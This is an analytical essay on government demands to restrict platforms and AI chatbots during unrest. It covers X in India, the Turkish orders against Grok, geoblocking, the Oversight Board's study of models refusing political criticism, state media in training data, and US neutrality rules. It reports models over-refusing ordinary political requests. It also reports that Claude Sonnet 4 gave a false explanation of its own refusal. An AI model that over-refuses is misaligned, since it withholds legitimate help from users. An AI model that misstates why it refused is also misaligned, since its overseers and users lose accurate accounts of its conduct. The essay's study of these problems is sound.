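Twitter's disputes with the Indian government often began in periods of unrest. During farmers' protests in February 2021, officials ordered it to block hundreds of accounts. The company restored some of them within hours. After officials threatened its staff with prison, it blocked many accounts again, this time only in India. In May 2025, during fighting between India and Pakistan, the company, now called X, announced that the government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts or face fines and prison for local employees. X objected publicly but complied, arguing that it was vital for Indians to have access to the platform, as Musk had argued about Turkey.

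The lawsuit that produced the compliance figures was about the procedure for ordering removals. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) describes two routes for removing content in India. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets ministries order a block under rules that require a committee to review the demand. Section 79 protects platforms from liability for what users post, but a platform can lose that protection if it ignores an official notice about unlawful content. Officials send these notices through Sahyog, a government portal launched in 2024. X argued that only section 69A allows the government to demand removals, and that the notices bypass that section's safeguards.

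The High Court of Karnataka rejected X's challenge to Sahyog on 24 September 2025. Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that Sahyog streamlined communication between agencies and platforms and was not an "instrument of censorship" (Plumber, 2025, *Sahyog Portal Not Instrument Of 'Censorship'*). He also ruled that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the constitution's guarantee of free speech to citizens. He wrote that no platform could treat the Indian market as a mere playground. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accused the 351-page judgment of paying "lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

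X appealed. In October 2025 the government allowed only senior officials to send such notices, which met part of the company's complaint. But in early 2026 India introduced a rule that gives platforms three hours after a notice to remove unlawful AI-generated content, according to Tech Policy Press. That leaves little time to translate a notice and check whether it is lawful.

This does not prove that compliance causes more demands. India has hundreds of millions of internet users and a new portal that makes notices easy to send, so the number of notices would probably have risen whatever X did. But complying with nine in ten did not earn X lighter treatment. Musk's Twitter also complied with most requests elsewhere. The Free Speech Project's *Twitter blocks content in Turkey prior to presidential election* cites a finding by the news site Rest of World that Twitter fully complied with 83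 percent of removal requests from governments and courts in Musk's first months as owner.

Government demands can also spread to the tools people switch to. In July 2026 officials restricted the internet in central Delhi during youth protests, and demonstrators turned to Bitchat, an app that passes messages between phones by Bluetooth. The government then ordered the app blocked, according to Scroll.in's *Amid youth protests, Centre directs blocking of messaging app* (2026). India's cybercrime agency also sent a notice to GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts the app's code. Deccan Chronicle's *Protesters Use Bitchat to Bypass Internet Shutdown; Govt Seeks Takedown* (2026) reported the agency's argument that terrorists and criminals could use Bitchat to keep communicating "despite legally imposed restrictions". Some AI models also run on a laptop or phone without a connection. A government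 that wanted to control those during unrest would have to approach the sites that distribute them, as India approached GitHub.

### The orders against Grok

Turkey was also the first country where a court blocked a chatbot's output. In early July 2025, after xAI loosened Grok's filters, it began answering users on X with obscenities, including some about Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and the Prophet Muhammad. On 9 July Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace blocked about 50 of its posts, according to Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025). Officials relied on laws that make such insults a crime.

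Ankara's chief prosecutor also asked a court to block Grok altogether. The court agreed and sent the order to the telecoms regulator, but the authorities never enforced it. The independent Turkish news site bianet noted that it was unclear whether anyone could block Grok without affecting X, because the chatbot is built into the platform. Meanwhile, xAI had reversed its filter change, which removed most of the reason for a ban.

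The July orders concerned insults, and officials did not cite unrest. On 11 September 2025 EngelliWeb, a Turkish project that tracks internet bans, reported a later order in which a court had blocked Grok's account on X to protect national security and public order. EngelliWeb could not name the court. Four days earlier the authorities had banned protests in six districts of Istanbul, and access to several social networks had deteriorated within hours, according to TechRound. The timing suggests a connection, but no published evidence links the order to the protests.

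X had not applied the September order when the reports appeared, and the order would have had little effect anyway. bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* explained that it covered only the account that replies to public posts, so people could still use the chatbot inside X.

The Turkish courts could block individual answers only because Grok publishes some of them as posts with their own web addresses. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude answers in private, so a court can only order a general rule or block the service. This leaves the provider less room between complying and being blocked than Twitter had.

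Governments have blocked chatbots more often for other reasons. Surfshark, which sells software for getting round blocks and so has an interest in the subject, counts 14 government bans in 13 countries. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for nearly a month in 2023 over privacy. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real women. Both restored it within weeks, after X promised safeguards. In these cases, the companies could make the changes governments asked for without hiding political information.

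Technical measurements cannot establish how often unrest leads to blocking. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) examined connections in 74 countries over 13 days in April 2026 and found ChatGPT fully blocked only in China, with signs of interference in 12 other countries. Pakistan, which was politically tense at the time, had the most interference, but Voidly had no earlier measurements for comparison and drew no conclusion about the cause.

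The public record for 2025 and 2026 contains court orders against Grok and total blackouts, but no clear case of a government threatening during unrest to block a provider unless it changed its chatbot's answers. Governments may make such demands in private, and this is harder to check because five governments refused the Oversight Board's information requests. For now, the argument about chatbots has to rest mostly on what happened to social networks.

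### What geoblocking can and cannot do

Geoblocking is the obvious compromise because it confines a restriction to the country that demanded it. It worked reasonably well for Twitter in Turkey because exiles and journalists abroad could still read the posts and tell others what the government had hidden.

A provider can do something similar with a chatbot. It can attach an extra instruction, a filter or a list of excluded websites to conversations that come from a particular country, and leave everyone else's alone. But the method has gaps that matter more for a chatbot than for a social network:

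- A change made in training affects every copy of the model, so a provider cannot confine it to one country.
- Other companies build chatbots into their own apps. The provider may see only the location of the company's server, which could be in Ireland while the user is in Istanbul.
- A filter that recognises a subject by Turkish words, and that the provider does not also limit by location, will catch Turkish speakers in Berlin.
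- People can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. Many install one during unrest, so the restriction falls mainly on people who are less confident with technology.

Some evidence suggests that local limits on speech reach users elsewhere. A Meta Oversight Board study found that leading AI systems, including American ones, were more likely to refuse to criticise restrictive governments (PBS News (2026)). Those refusals may come from training data or general caution, so they do not prove that a geoblock affected users in other countries. The risk from a geoblock is more practical, because staff have to maintain separate rules for each country, and under pressure it is easier to apply the strictest ones everywhere.

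A working geoblock also makes it harder for the provider to refuse the next request. Once it has built a filter for one interior ministry, it can no longer tell another that filtering is impossible. It would need to refuse on principle, and the second ministry will ask why the principle did not apply to the first.

The harder problem is that users cannot see what a chatbot leaves out. Twitter could notify the people whose accounts it restricted, and they complained loudly, but when a chatbot avoids a subject there is no author to notify. The Global Network Initiative recommends that companies notify users case by case when a government restricts an AI service, where the law allows it. A chatbot could do this in its refusal by stating that a government order prevents it from answering in that country. Users would then know to look elsewhere, which would resolve most of the objection about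 hidden omissions. If a government forbids even that statement, it is asking the provider to deceive its users, which is a much better reason to refuse than the loss of one topic.

Staying also keeps user data within the government's reach. Protesters may have told a chatbot where they plan to meet or asked it to draft a leaflet. Abdalla reports technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy's warning that AI agents connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may also have access to private communications and login credentials. A provider that opens a local office to avoid a block, as Nigeria wanted Twitter to do, will find it harder to refuse when the police ask for these records. The provider can reduce this risk by deleting records quickly and keeping none in the country.

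### Whether cutting people off reduces violence

Research gives little support to governments' main justification for shutdowns, which is that they calm unrest. If that were true, a provider would have a strong reason to cooperate.

India is the best place to study the question because its state governments have carried out about half of the world's known shutdowns. Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, used statistical models to compare protest and violence in Indian states with and without a shutdown in force. Shutdowns were associated with increases in violent action much more strongly than with increases in peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that people whose phones lose their connection turn from peaceful marches to riots because riots need much less communication and planning. Shutdowns disrupted organised peaceful protest, but very inconsistently. When state violence accompanied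 a shutdown, peaceful action increased.

This correlation may overstate the effect of the shutdowns. Officials cut the internet where they expect trouble, so violence would be higher in those places even if the shutdowns did nothing. A better test would compare two similar places facing the same unrest, only one of which lost its connection. Such comparisons are hard to find because officials do not choose places at random.

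Research on other countries has the same weakness but points to the same conclusion. On 28 January 2011 Egypt's government cut off almost all internet and mobile phone service. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo then spread from Tahrir Square to many more parts of the city, partly because people had to go outside to find out what was happening. Activists had also called for mass protests that day, a Friday, so the shutdown can't explain all of the spread. In a 2015 study of Syria's civil war, the political scientist Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings with network outages and found that government forces killed significantly more people during the outages.

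Together, these studies make it hard to believe that shutdowns reliably reduce violence, though they do not establish how much violence shutdowns cause. Shutdowns also raise concerns about the state's own conduct. Rosson and Anthonio counted at least 70 shutdowns in 2025 that coincided with grave abuses such as killings and torture, which are harder to document when people cannot send videos.

Restricting one chatbot is far milder than a shutdown and could have different effects. If a filter stops a model repeating a false rumour that a mosque is on fire, people can still phone home or plan a peaceful march, so the filter avoids the mechanism Rydzak describes. The provider could also correct the rumour and link to the fire service. An order to stop discussing the protests altogether is more like a small shutdown. It removes information that people use to stay out of danger, and officials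 have no good evidence that this will make the streets calmer.

### Being blocked and walking out

Fortune reported that Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, rebuked Twitter for its decision in Turkey, pointing out that Wikipedia had faced the same choice and refused to comply. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 over articles that described links between the Turkish state and jihadist groups in Syria. The foundation that runs Wikipedia would not remove the articles and went to court. Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled in December 2019 that the block violated free expression, and the authorities lifted it the next month.

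Wales was right that refusal can succeed, but Turks went without Wikipedia for nearly three years. Refusing was also easier for Wikipedia because it sells no advertising and had no office in Turkey for the police to visit. A company with local staff and large revenues would find it much harder to keep refusing, and governments know this.

Refusal can also fail to end censorship. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and redirected users to its uncensored Hong Kong site. Chinese censorship continued, and Google's rival Baidu took most of the market. There was some value in Google no longer taking part in the censorship, but people in China ended up with less access to information.

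In Nepal, public protest ended a platform ban that the companies could not end themselves. On 4 September 2025 the government banned 26 platforms that had failed to meet new registration requirements. Mass protests followed and soon turned to corruption and the economy. Security forces used lethal force against protesters, and more than 75 people died in the unrest, according to Rosson and Anthonio. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards. No company should plan on a ban ending this way, or want to.

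These cases suggest that a company's threat to accept a block carries weight when it has little to lose in the country and ordinary people would miss the service badly. Users usually wouldn't miss a single AI provider that much, because they can switch to a rival within minutes. If the main providers all refused the same kind of demand, a government would have to block all of them, and many more people would notice. Providers can make a joint refusal more likely by publishing in advance which restrictions they will not accept, since a government then knows that pressing one of them privately will achieve little.

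A provider that decides to refuse should usually keep the service running and let the government block it. If the company withdraws first, officials can blame it for leaving, and even people who would have used a VPN to get around a block lose the service. A government that blocks the service has to give an order that can be challenged in court, as Wikipedia and the organisations that sued Nigeria did. If either service had withdrawn voluntarily, there would have been no government decision to challenge.

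## What neutrality requires

A provider that refuses every government's requests can call itself neutral, and so can a provider that grants similar requests from all of them. They mean different things by the word. People who argue about neutral AI models usually have at least one of these four ideas in mind:

- Balance: the model takes no side in its answers.
- Equal treatment: the provider handles similar requests from different governments in the same way.
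- Consistency: the model gives the same answer in every country.
- Independence: no state steers the model.

### One request from a country at war

Suppose two countries, Arland and Besk, are fighting over their border. A shell kills thirty people in a market in Besk, and UN observers conclude that Arland's army fired it. Arland blames Besk. Arland's information ministry asks an AI provider to have its chatbot tell people in Arland who ask about the shelling that nobody knows who was responsible. A month earlier, the provider had agreed to a similar request from Besk about a bombed school.

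Equal treatment seems to favour agreeing to Arland's request, since Besk got what it asked for. But then two governments would be steering the chatbot, and the provider would have given up more of its independence. If it limits the change to Arland, people on either side of the border will get different accounts of the same deaths. Using the ministry's wording worldwide would be consistent but would mislead even more people.

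The provider could instead refuse Arland and withdraw its earlier concession to Besk. That would satisfy equal treatment, consistency and independence, but Arland's ministry would complain about balance, because the chatbot would tell people that Arland's army fired the shell. The ministry would prefer it to say that nobody knows who fired the shell, which sounds more neutral but is inaccurate.

Balance therefore has to allow the model to take a side on some questions. If a user asks whether the border is worth fighting over, the model can set out the main positions and leave the choice to the user. If the user asks who fired the shell, the model should follow the evidence and mention that Arland disputes it. It should hold both governments to the same standard of evidence, even if the results embarrass one of them far more often. Before the observers reported, "nobody knows" was the right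 answer, so a request to say that could be reasonable then and an attempt to mislead people a few days later.

### Criticism of ten governments

Refusing requests makes a model independent only if its answers were free of government influence to begin with. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models in March 2026: two each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, and one each from Meta and xAI. It covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States), with four targets in each, such as a named leader or the government as a whole.

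The researchers made seven requests about each target. They asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, an argument justifying violence and a limerick endorsing it. They repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the ten governments' laws apply.

The models refused 14 percent of requests for flyers and ordinary limericks about the freer places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The other requests did not show this gap. For both groups, the models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time and refused more than 90 percent of the violent requests.

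Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five flyers the researchers requested against President Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to criticise President Erdoğan of Turkey, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It did not apply such a rule, and the Board warns that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

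The opinions were more mixed. Models that gave an opinion were more likely to recommend supporting governments in the freer group, but also more likely to say there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive governments. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent mentioned risk in the reasoning or answer, compared with 12 percent of such responses for the freer group. Protesting is more dangerous in Riyadh than in Tokyo, so some of this advice reflects concern for the user.

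Concern for the user may also explain part of the gap in flyers. The Board worries that a model might not help people in Brisbane, where their protest is legal, demonstrate against China. But the researchers began their flyer request by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model could reasonably have assumed the user was there too. A request that placed the protest in Brisbane would have tested the Board's worry directly.

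The results for Taiwan also complicate the idea that models are absorbing restrictive laws. Taiwan protects political speech, so its laws cannot explain why models refused requests about it more often than requests about one of the restrictive countries. The models may be cautious about anything they associate with political tension, including subjects that anger Beijing. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, thinks the results clearly imply that models somehow reflect repressive countries' speech restrictions, according to the commentary *An Export We Don't Want*. The Board's report leaves the cause open, since training data, later training and deliberate rules could all contribute.

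The study is also limited because its thousands of responses cover only ten places, which the researchers chose themselves. They estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but the margin of error ran from about 3 to 27. Some of their figures for individual models are inconsistent, so the totals are more reliable. They tested the underlying models with the cloud companies' extra safety filters off, so the finished chatbots might have given different results. The companies have since released newer models.

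Even with these limits, the study found a large difference in how models treated governments, and there is no evidence that any of the five restrictive governments had asked an American company for different treatment.

### How a controlled press gets into a model

One likely source of such favouritism is the text that models learn from. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated this in six linked studies, five of them about China, in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026). They started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models.

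They found matches in 3.1 million documents, 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove most of this material by excluding official websites.

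Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested their models indirectly. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that those phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave extra training to Llama 2, a small model that anyone can download and modify. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China was a democratic country.

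The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, translated into a single language, without knowing which language the question had been asked in. For questions about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language version as more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, they did so about half the time, as expected by chance. When an AI system judged the answers, the gap was wider for larger models, at 88 percent for Claude Opus and 69 percent for Claude Sonnet. Answers to questions that real users had asked showed the same pattern.

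In their last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its main language. They asked commercial models nearly 5,000 questions in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. The pattern held when they compared the local-language answers with Chinese or Spanish ones instead.

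The Llama experiment is the strongest evidence that state media can cause a slant, but nobody outside the companies knows how closely it resembles commercial training. The other results may have innocent explanations. For example, people who write in Chinese may think better of their government than people who write about it in English. The percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slightly warmer tone counts as much as a flat contradiction. The researchers concede that no single study is decisive, but they found the same patterns when they repeated three of the studies on newer models. They believe the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

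A provider could turn down every request from a government and still pass on that government's version of events to people who ask in its language, if its model draws on press that the government controls. This matters most in the first days of a crisis, when the government may have written most of what is available in the local language. To be neutral, the provider would have to look for the slant and correct it, for example by asking its model the same question in several languages and investigating large differences. Automatically translating every question into English would hide the differences without removing the influence, and the English-language press has its own biases. Any correction requires the provider to judge which account is better supported, and a government that benefited from the slant will probably call the correction political.

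### Washington's definition

Some governments define neutrality themselves. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts, and must acknowledge uncertainty. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), the only dogma the order names.

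The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them. In 2024 Google stopped Gemini from making images of people after users publicised results like these. But the order's definition of DEI also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. If a housing official asks a model what researchers have found about discrimination by landlords, a truthful answer may have to use those concepts. *GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts on a draft federal contract clause based on the order, also identifies a tension between the neutrality and truthfulness requirements.

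The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an 11 December memo, contains instructions to agencies for applying the order. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that companies seeking contracts would have to measure and disclose their models' political bias.

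The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, drafted the contract clause in March 2026 and softened it after companies objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version would give a company written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government cancelled its contract for breaking the terms. The June version would also cap the company's potential cost of removing its model.

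Four advocacy groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), welcomed many of the changes in August but asked the GSA to drop the "unbiased AI" terms as ill-defined (summarised in EPIC 2026). Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, had objected that the December memo lets companies evaluate themselves and scrutinises existing contracts only weakly. The two complaints are compatible, even though one asks for less regulation and the other for stricter checks, because a vague rule with weak checks invites selective enforcement, as Brazil's broad election rule does.

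### What a buyer may choose

The government's best reply is that, as a customer, it may choose what it buys. An agency that wants a model to summarise benefit rules has no duty to pay for one with political opinions, and both courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon accepted that the government could choose its supplier. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold privately. A company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results, and may keep ideological judgements in a model if users can readily see them, so it could comply without changing the model's answers.

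This is a good defence of the order as written. It would be weaker if companies changed the models they sell to everyone to win federal contracts, which could happen because maintaining a separate federal version costs money. There is little sign of this so far. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the US think tank Brookings, tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed much in response to politics in Washington. It adds that nobody can remove political bias from these models entirely, so a company can never be sure that it has met a demand for neutrality.

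Officials have also tried to influence AI companies by means other than government purchasing. At the signing, Trump encouraged "all American companies" to reject what he called Marxism in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A president may make such an appeal if he attaches no threat to it. But in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate almost any company for deceiving consumers, asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) called the premise speculative and contrasted it with the Oversight Board's evidence of a real problem. The Commission is acting as a regulator, so the argument that a buyer is free to choose what it buys does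 not apply.

The Supreme Court has drawn a similar line for public money. In 2013 it struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal funds to fight HIV declare their opposition to prostitution, because the government was using its grants to control what they said outside the programme. Under that decision, a government contract can probably set terms for the chatbot on an agency's computers, but probably not for the company's public chatbot.

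### The chatbot that stopped discussing 2020

The government, already a buyer of AI, began publishing AI answers when Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. The site's chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok and draws its answers from about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built it, and the GSA operates it (Stan, 2026, *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics*).

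Reporters soon found that Trump's new AI website, America.gov, contradicted him. It said that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 election result, and that federal climate pages attribute recent warming largely to human emissions. Weissert (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, that the site began replying that it could not answer "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

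The refusals were inconsistent. The next morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won in 2020 but told her colleague in Arkansas that Biden had, according to her article *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026). By the time the article appeared later that day, the chatbot was answering her again. It also continued to reject Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

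Nobody outside the government knows why the answers changed. Someone may have edited the system prompt. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a model's responses may vary by chance when a question is close to what it treats as too political. He added that Gemini and Grok may handle such a question differently, and that the site reuses some stored answers. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information. The timing of the first refusals makes a deliberate change plausible, but the inflation answer and the chatbot's return to 2020 suggest that any attempt to protect the president was half-hearted.

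The government could reasonably limit a chatbot for public services to questions about passports and Medicare, and that limit would be balanced if it excluded every political subject equally. But who won a past election is a matter of public record, and the National Archives, a federal agency, publishes the electoral votes. The chatbot classed election results as "political commentary" when it refused to answer Lotz. If a fact becomes political because a politician denies it, any politician can remove an inconvenient fact from a neutral chatbot by disputing it. The executive order's truthfulness principle offers little protection, because a model that declines to answer has not stated anything false.

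There is no evidence that anyone asked Google or xAI to change their models for the site. A customer can usually write its own system prompt, so the GSA would not have needed to ask. The providers' main responsibility is to keep a government customer's instructions out of the chatbots that everyone else uses. This will matter more from early 2027, when the government plans to let people apply for services through America.gov, which will bring the site many more users.

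### Would you do it for the other side?

A provider can test a government request by asking whether it would do the same for the opposing party or a rival state. An attorney general who objects to a chatbot's ranking of presidents, as Missouri's did, would probably not welcome the same letter from a Democrat about a Democratic president. The Oversight Board's researchers tested answers in a similar way, changing only the names in a request. The test takes little effort, and staff can apply it within an hour of a phone call from a ministry.

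A neutrality test catches favouritism but not censorship that falls equally on everyone. A provider willing to hide protests for any government that asked would pass. The Oversight Board found that GPT-5.2 refused 23 percent of requests for critical flyers and limericks about freer places and 24 percent of those about restrictive ones. The model treated the two groups almost equally, but it still refused nearly a quarter of requests to criticise a government. Brazil's ban on recommending candidates also passes because it covers every party, although it tends to favour incumbents.

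The test can also mislead when the two cases differ in more than the names. Someone who objects to the EU's ban on RT might ask whether the EU would ban a Ukrainian state broadcaster too, but Ukraine had not invaded anyone. For a fair comparison, the provider has to keep the evidence, legal basis and likely harm the same and change only who is asking.

A provider that fails the test may still be right to act. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses in widely used encryption, and would surely not have told China's security ministry. That is not neutral between states, and foreign customers are entitled to take that into account. But both companies are subject to American law, and an adversary could have used the information to read other countries' secrets. In such cases the provider has to justify its decision by the danger involved and cannot claim to treat everyone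 alike.

The people applying the test may also deceive themselves, since those who dislike a party will easily imagine that its request would have been less reasonable. A provider can reduce this bias by having one person remove the names from a request before another decides on it, or by checking how it responded the last time a different government asked for something similar.

Because the test begins with a request, it also misses the influence that Waight and colleagues described. China's Publicity Department did not have to contact OpenAI or Anthropic for their models to give more favourable answers in Chinese. To find this favouritism, a provider has to test its own model by changing the names and language in its questions, even when no government has made a request.

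## Which requests are legitimate and who decides

A provider that treats every government alike still needs a standard for which requests deserve compliance. People who argue about this usually start from who is asking, how they ask, or what they ask for.

A state can have the power to enforce a demand without having a right to be obeyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised October 2025) distinguishes de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey it, from moral authority. Some philosophers add that a state can be justified in issuing and enforcing a rule even if nobody has a duty to obey it. So a ministry may be right to ask a provider to change a model's behaviour, and the provider may still be free to refuse.

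### An elected government outranks a company

The argument from elections is that decisions about public danger belong to people whom citizens can remove. Citizens of a democracy can vote out ministers but not chief executives, so when a government and a company disagree about a danger, the company should give way. A company that ignores an elected government's warnings about an epidemic is putting its own judgement above that of millions of voters.

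An election gives power to institutions, within limits, so a law that a parliament has debated has a much better claim to represent voters than a private call from a minister's aide. The appeal to elections is also weakest where governments most want to make it. Voters need independent information to judge their government, so a government that restricts what a chatbot says about its conduct damages the process that gave it authority. A provider's foreign users did not elect that government at all. Elections can't be the only source of legitimacy, since a provider has good reason to follow a flood warning from an absolute monarchy.

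A government might reply that the company accepted its authority by entering the market. The philosopher John Locke thought that people who live in a country tacitly consent to its laws. David Hume objected that most people can't afford to leave, and compared them to a man who was carried aboard a ship and can escape the captain only by jumping into the sea. Hume's objection applies less to a company, which chose the market and can usually leave it. But the company can consent only for itself, so it can agree to pay taxes and follow safety rules but can't give up its users' freedom to receive information.

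### A written order, whatever the regime

According to the argument from procedure, a government request is legitimate if it is a written, lawful and reviewable order, whatever the character of the regime. A phone call doesn't qualify, even from an admired democracy. The reasoning is that officials find it harder to abuse power when they have to name a law, sign the order and defend it before a judge. Companies are also badly placed to assess governments, whereas their staff can apply a rule about form at any hour in any country.

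Yahoo's experience in China is the standard objection to treating every lawful order as legitimate. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for emailing an overseas website a summary of the government's instructions to the press about the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. Yahoo had given the authorities information that helped to identify him, and said in its defence that it had to obey Chinese law. That demand was for user data, but the same problem applies to a chatbot's answers, because a government that controls its legislature and courts can produce a legally valid order for almost anything.

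Good procedure can also make censorship routine. In *Censorship via Automated Platforms*, the Global Network Initiative warns that limited takedown systems could expand to other kinds of content and other authorities, and eventually let governments censor directly and in real time. India's Sahyog portal sends written notices under a statute, and a court has approved it, but its notices are still easy to send in bulk.

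A provider needs a written order only when an official wants it to act without being persuaded. Requiring one for every request would exclude useful warnings. Election officials who tell a company that its chatbot has the wrong voting deadline, for example, may have no order to offer. Philosophers distinguish a doctor's diagnosis, which is a reason to believe something, from a commander's order, which is meant to be a reason to do something. A provider can treat an informal warning like the diagnosis, check it, and correct the chatbot if the warning is true.

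### Rights that no procedure can override

The argument from rights is that people have some rights against every government, and that a company does wrong if it helps to violate them, no matter who gave the order or how carefully a lawyer drafted it. This explains what was wrong in Shi Tao's case and why a majority vote would not make it acceptable for a chatbot to help the police find members of a persecuted religion.

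Most disputes are less clear, because freedom of expression is not absolute. International law permits restrictions that pass the three-part test, so a provider that promises never to help violate rights still has to judge whether a particular restriction is necessary. The government may have the best evidence on that and refuse to share it. A company can also present its commercial interests as a defence of its users' rights.

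Other philosophers would object that some goods, such as basic security, need everyone's cooperation, and that a state cannot provide them if each person may opt out. A provider might answer that its refusal makes no difference, since an attacker can always ask another chatbot. But the political philosopher Christopher Wellman argues that people who benefit from a fair collective effort owe it their share, even if no single contribution matters, and the same argument applies to providers. A provider that refused to filter bomb recipes while its rivals filtered them would gain customers from their restraint.

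That reasoning has limits. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, and argued that they can't demand a day's work from someone just because he heard the music. Defenders of the fairness principle answer that it applies only to goods that nobody can do without. A filter against bomb recipes plausibly serves such a good, but one that spares a minister embarrassment is much more like the music, which people can do without.

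### Raz's test of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anybody could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, which he called the service conception, is that authority is justified when it serves the people under it. On this view, people should normally accept someone's directives as binding if following them would help them act better on the reasons they already have than trying to work out for themselves what those reasons require.

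The theory also holds that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people receiving them. Its final claim is that a legitimate directive replaces at least some of the recipients' own reasons, so that they follow it without weighing the matter again.

A provider already has reasons to avoid getting people killed, to tell its users the truth, and to respect their choices. Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town with two safe roads out. If half the chatbots recommend one road and half the other, fire engines may find both full of cars. Once the emergency office picks the northern road, that road becomes the right one to recommend because the office picked it. Raz regarded the ability to coordinate people like this as a major, perhaps the main, source of political authority. The office probably also knows more about the fire than the provider does.

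Raz's theory justifies authority case by case, so the same government can have authority over one request and not another. If the office also asks chatbots not to mention that it ignored warnings about dry undergrowth, there is nothing to coordinate, and the office is a biased judge of its own conduct. Raz also allowed that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well, and what citizens think of their government is an obvious candidate.

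The threat of a fine does not help the government meet Raz's test, because the reasons that matter must apply independently of the order. A company that obeys to avoid a penalty may be acting sensibly, but the penalty exists only because of the order.

Secrecy makes the test harder to pass. Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises his theory over that condition. In a security crisis, the state's claim to obedience often rests on intelligence it won't disclose. A provider can then judge the request by little except the agency's record and whether the agency gains from the answer. The condition may be demanding, but without it any agency could earn obedience by claiming secret knowledge.

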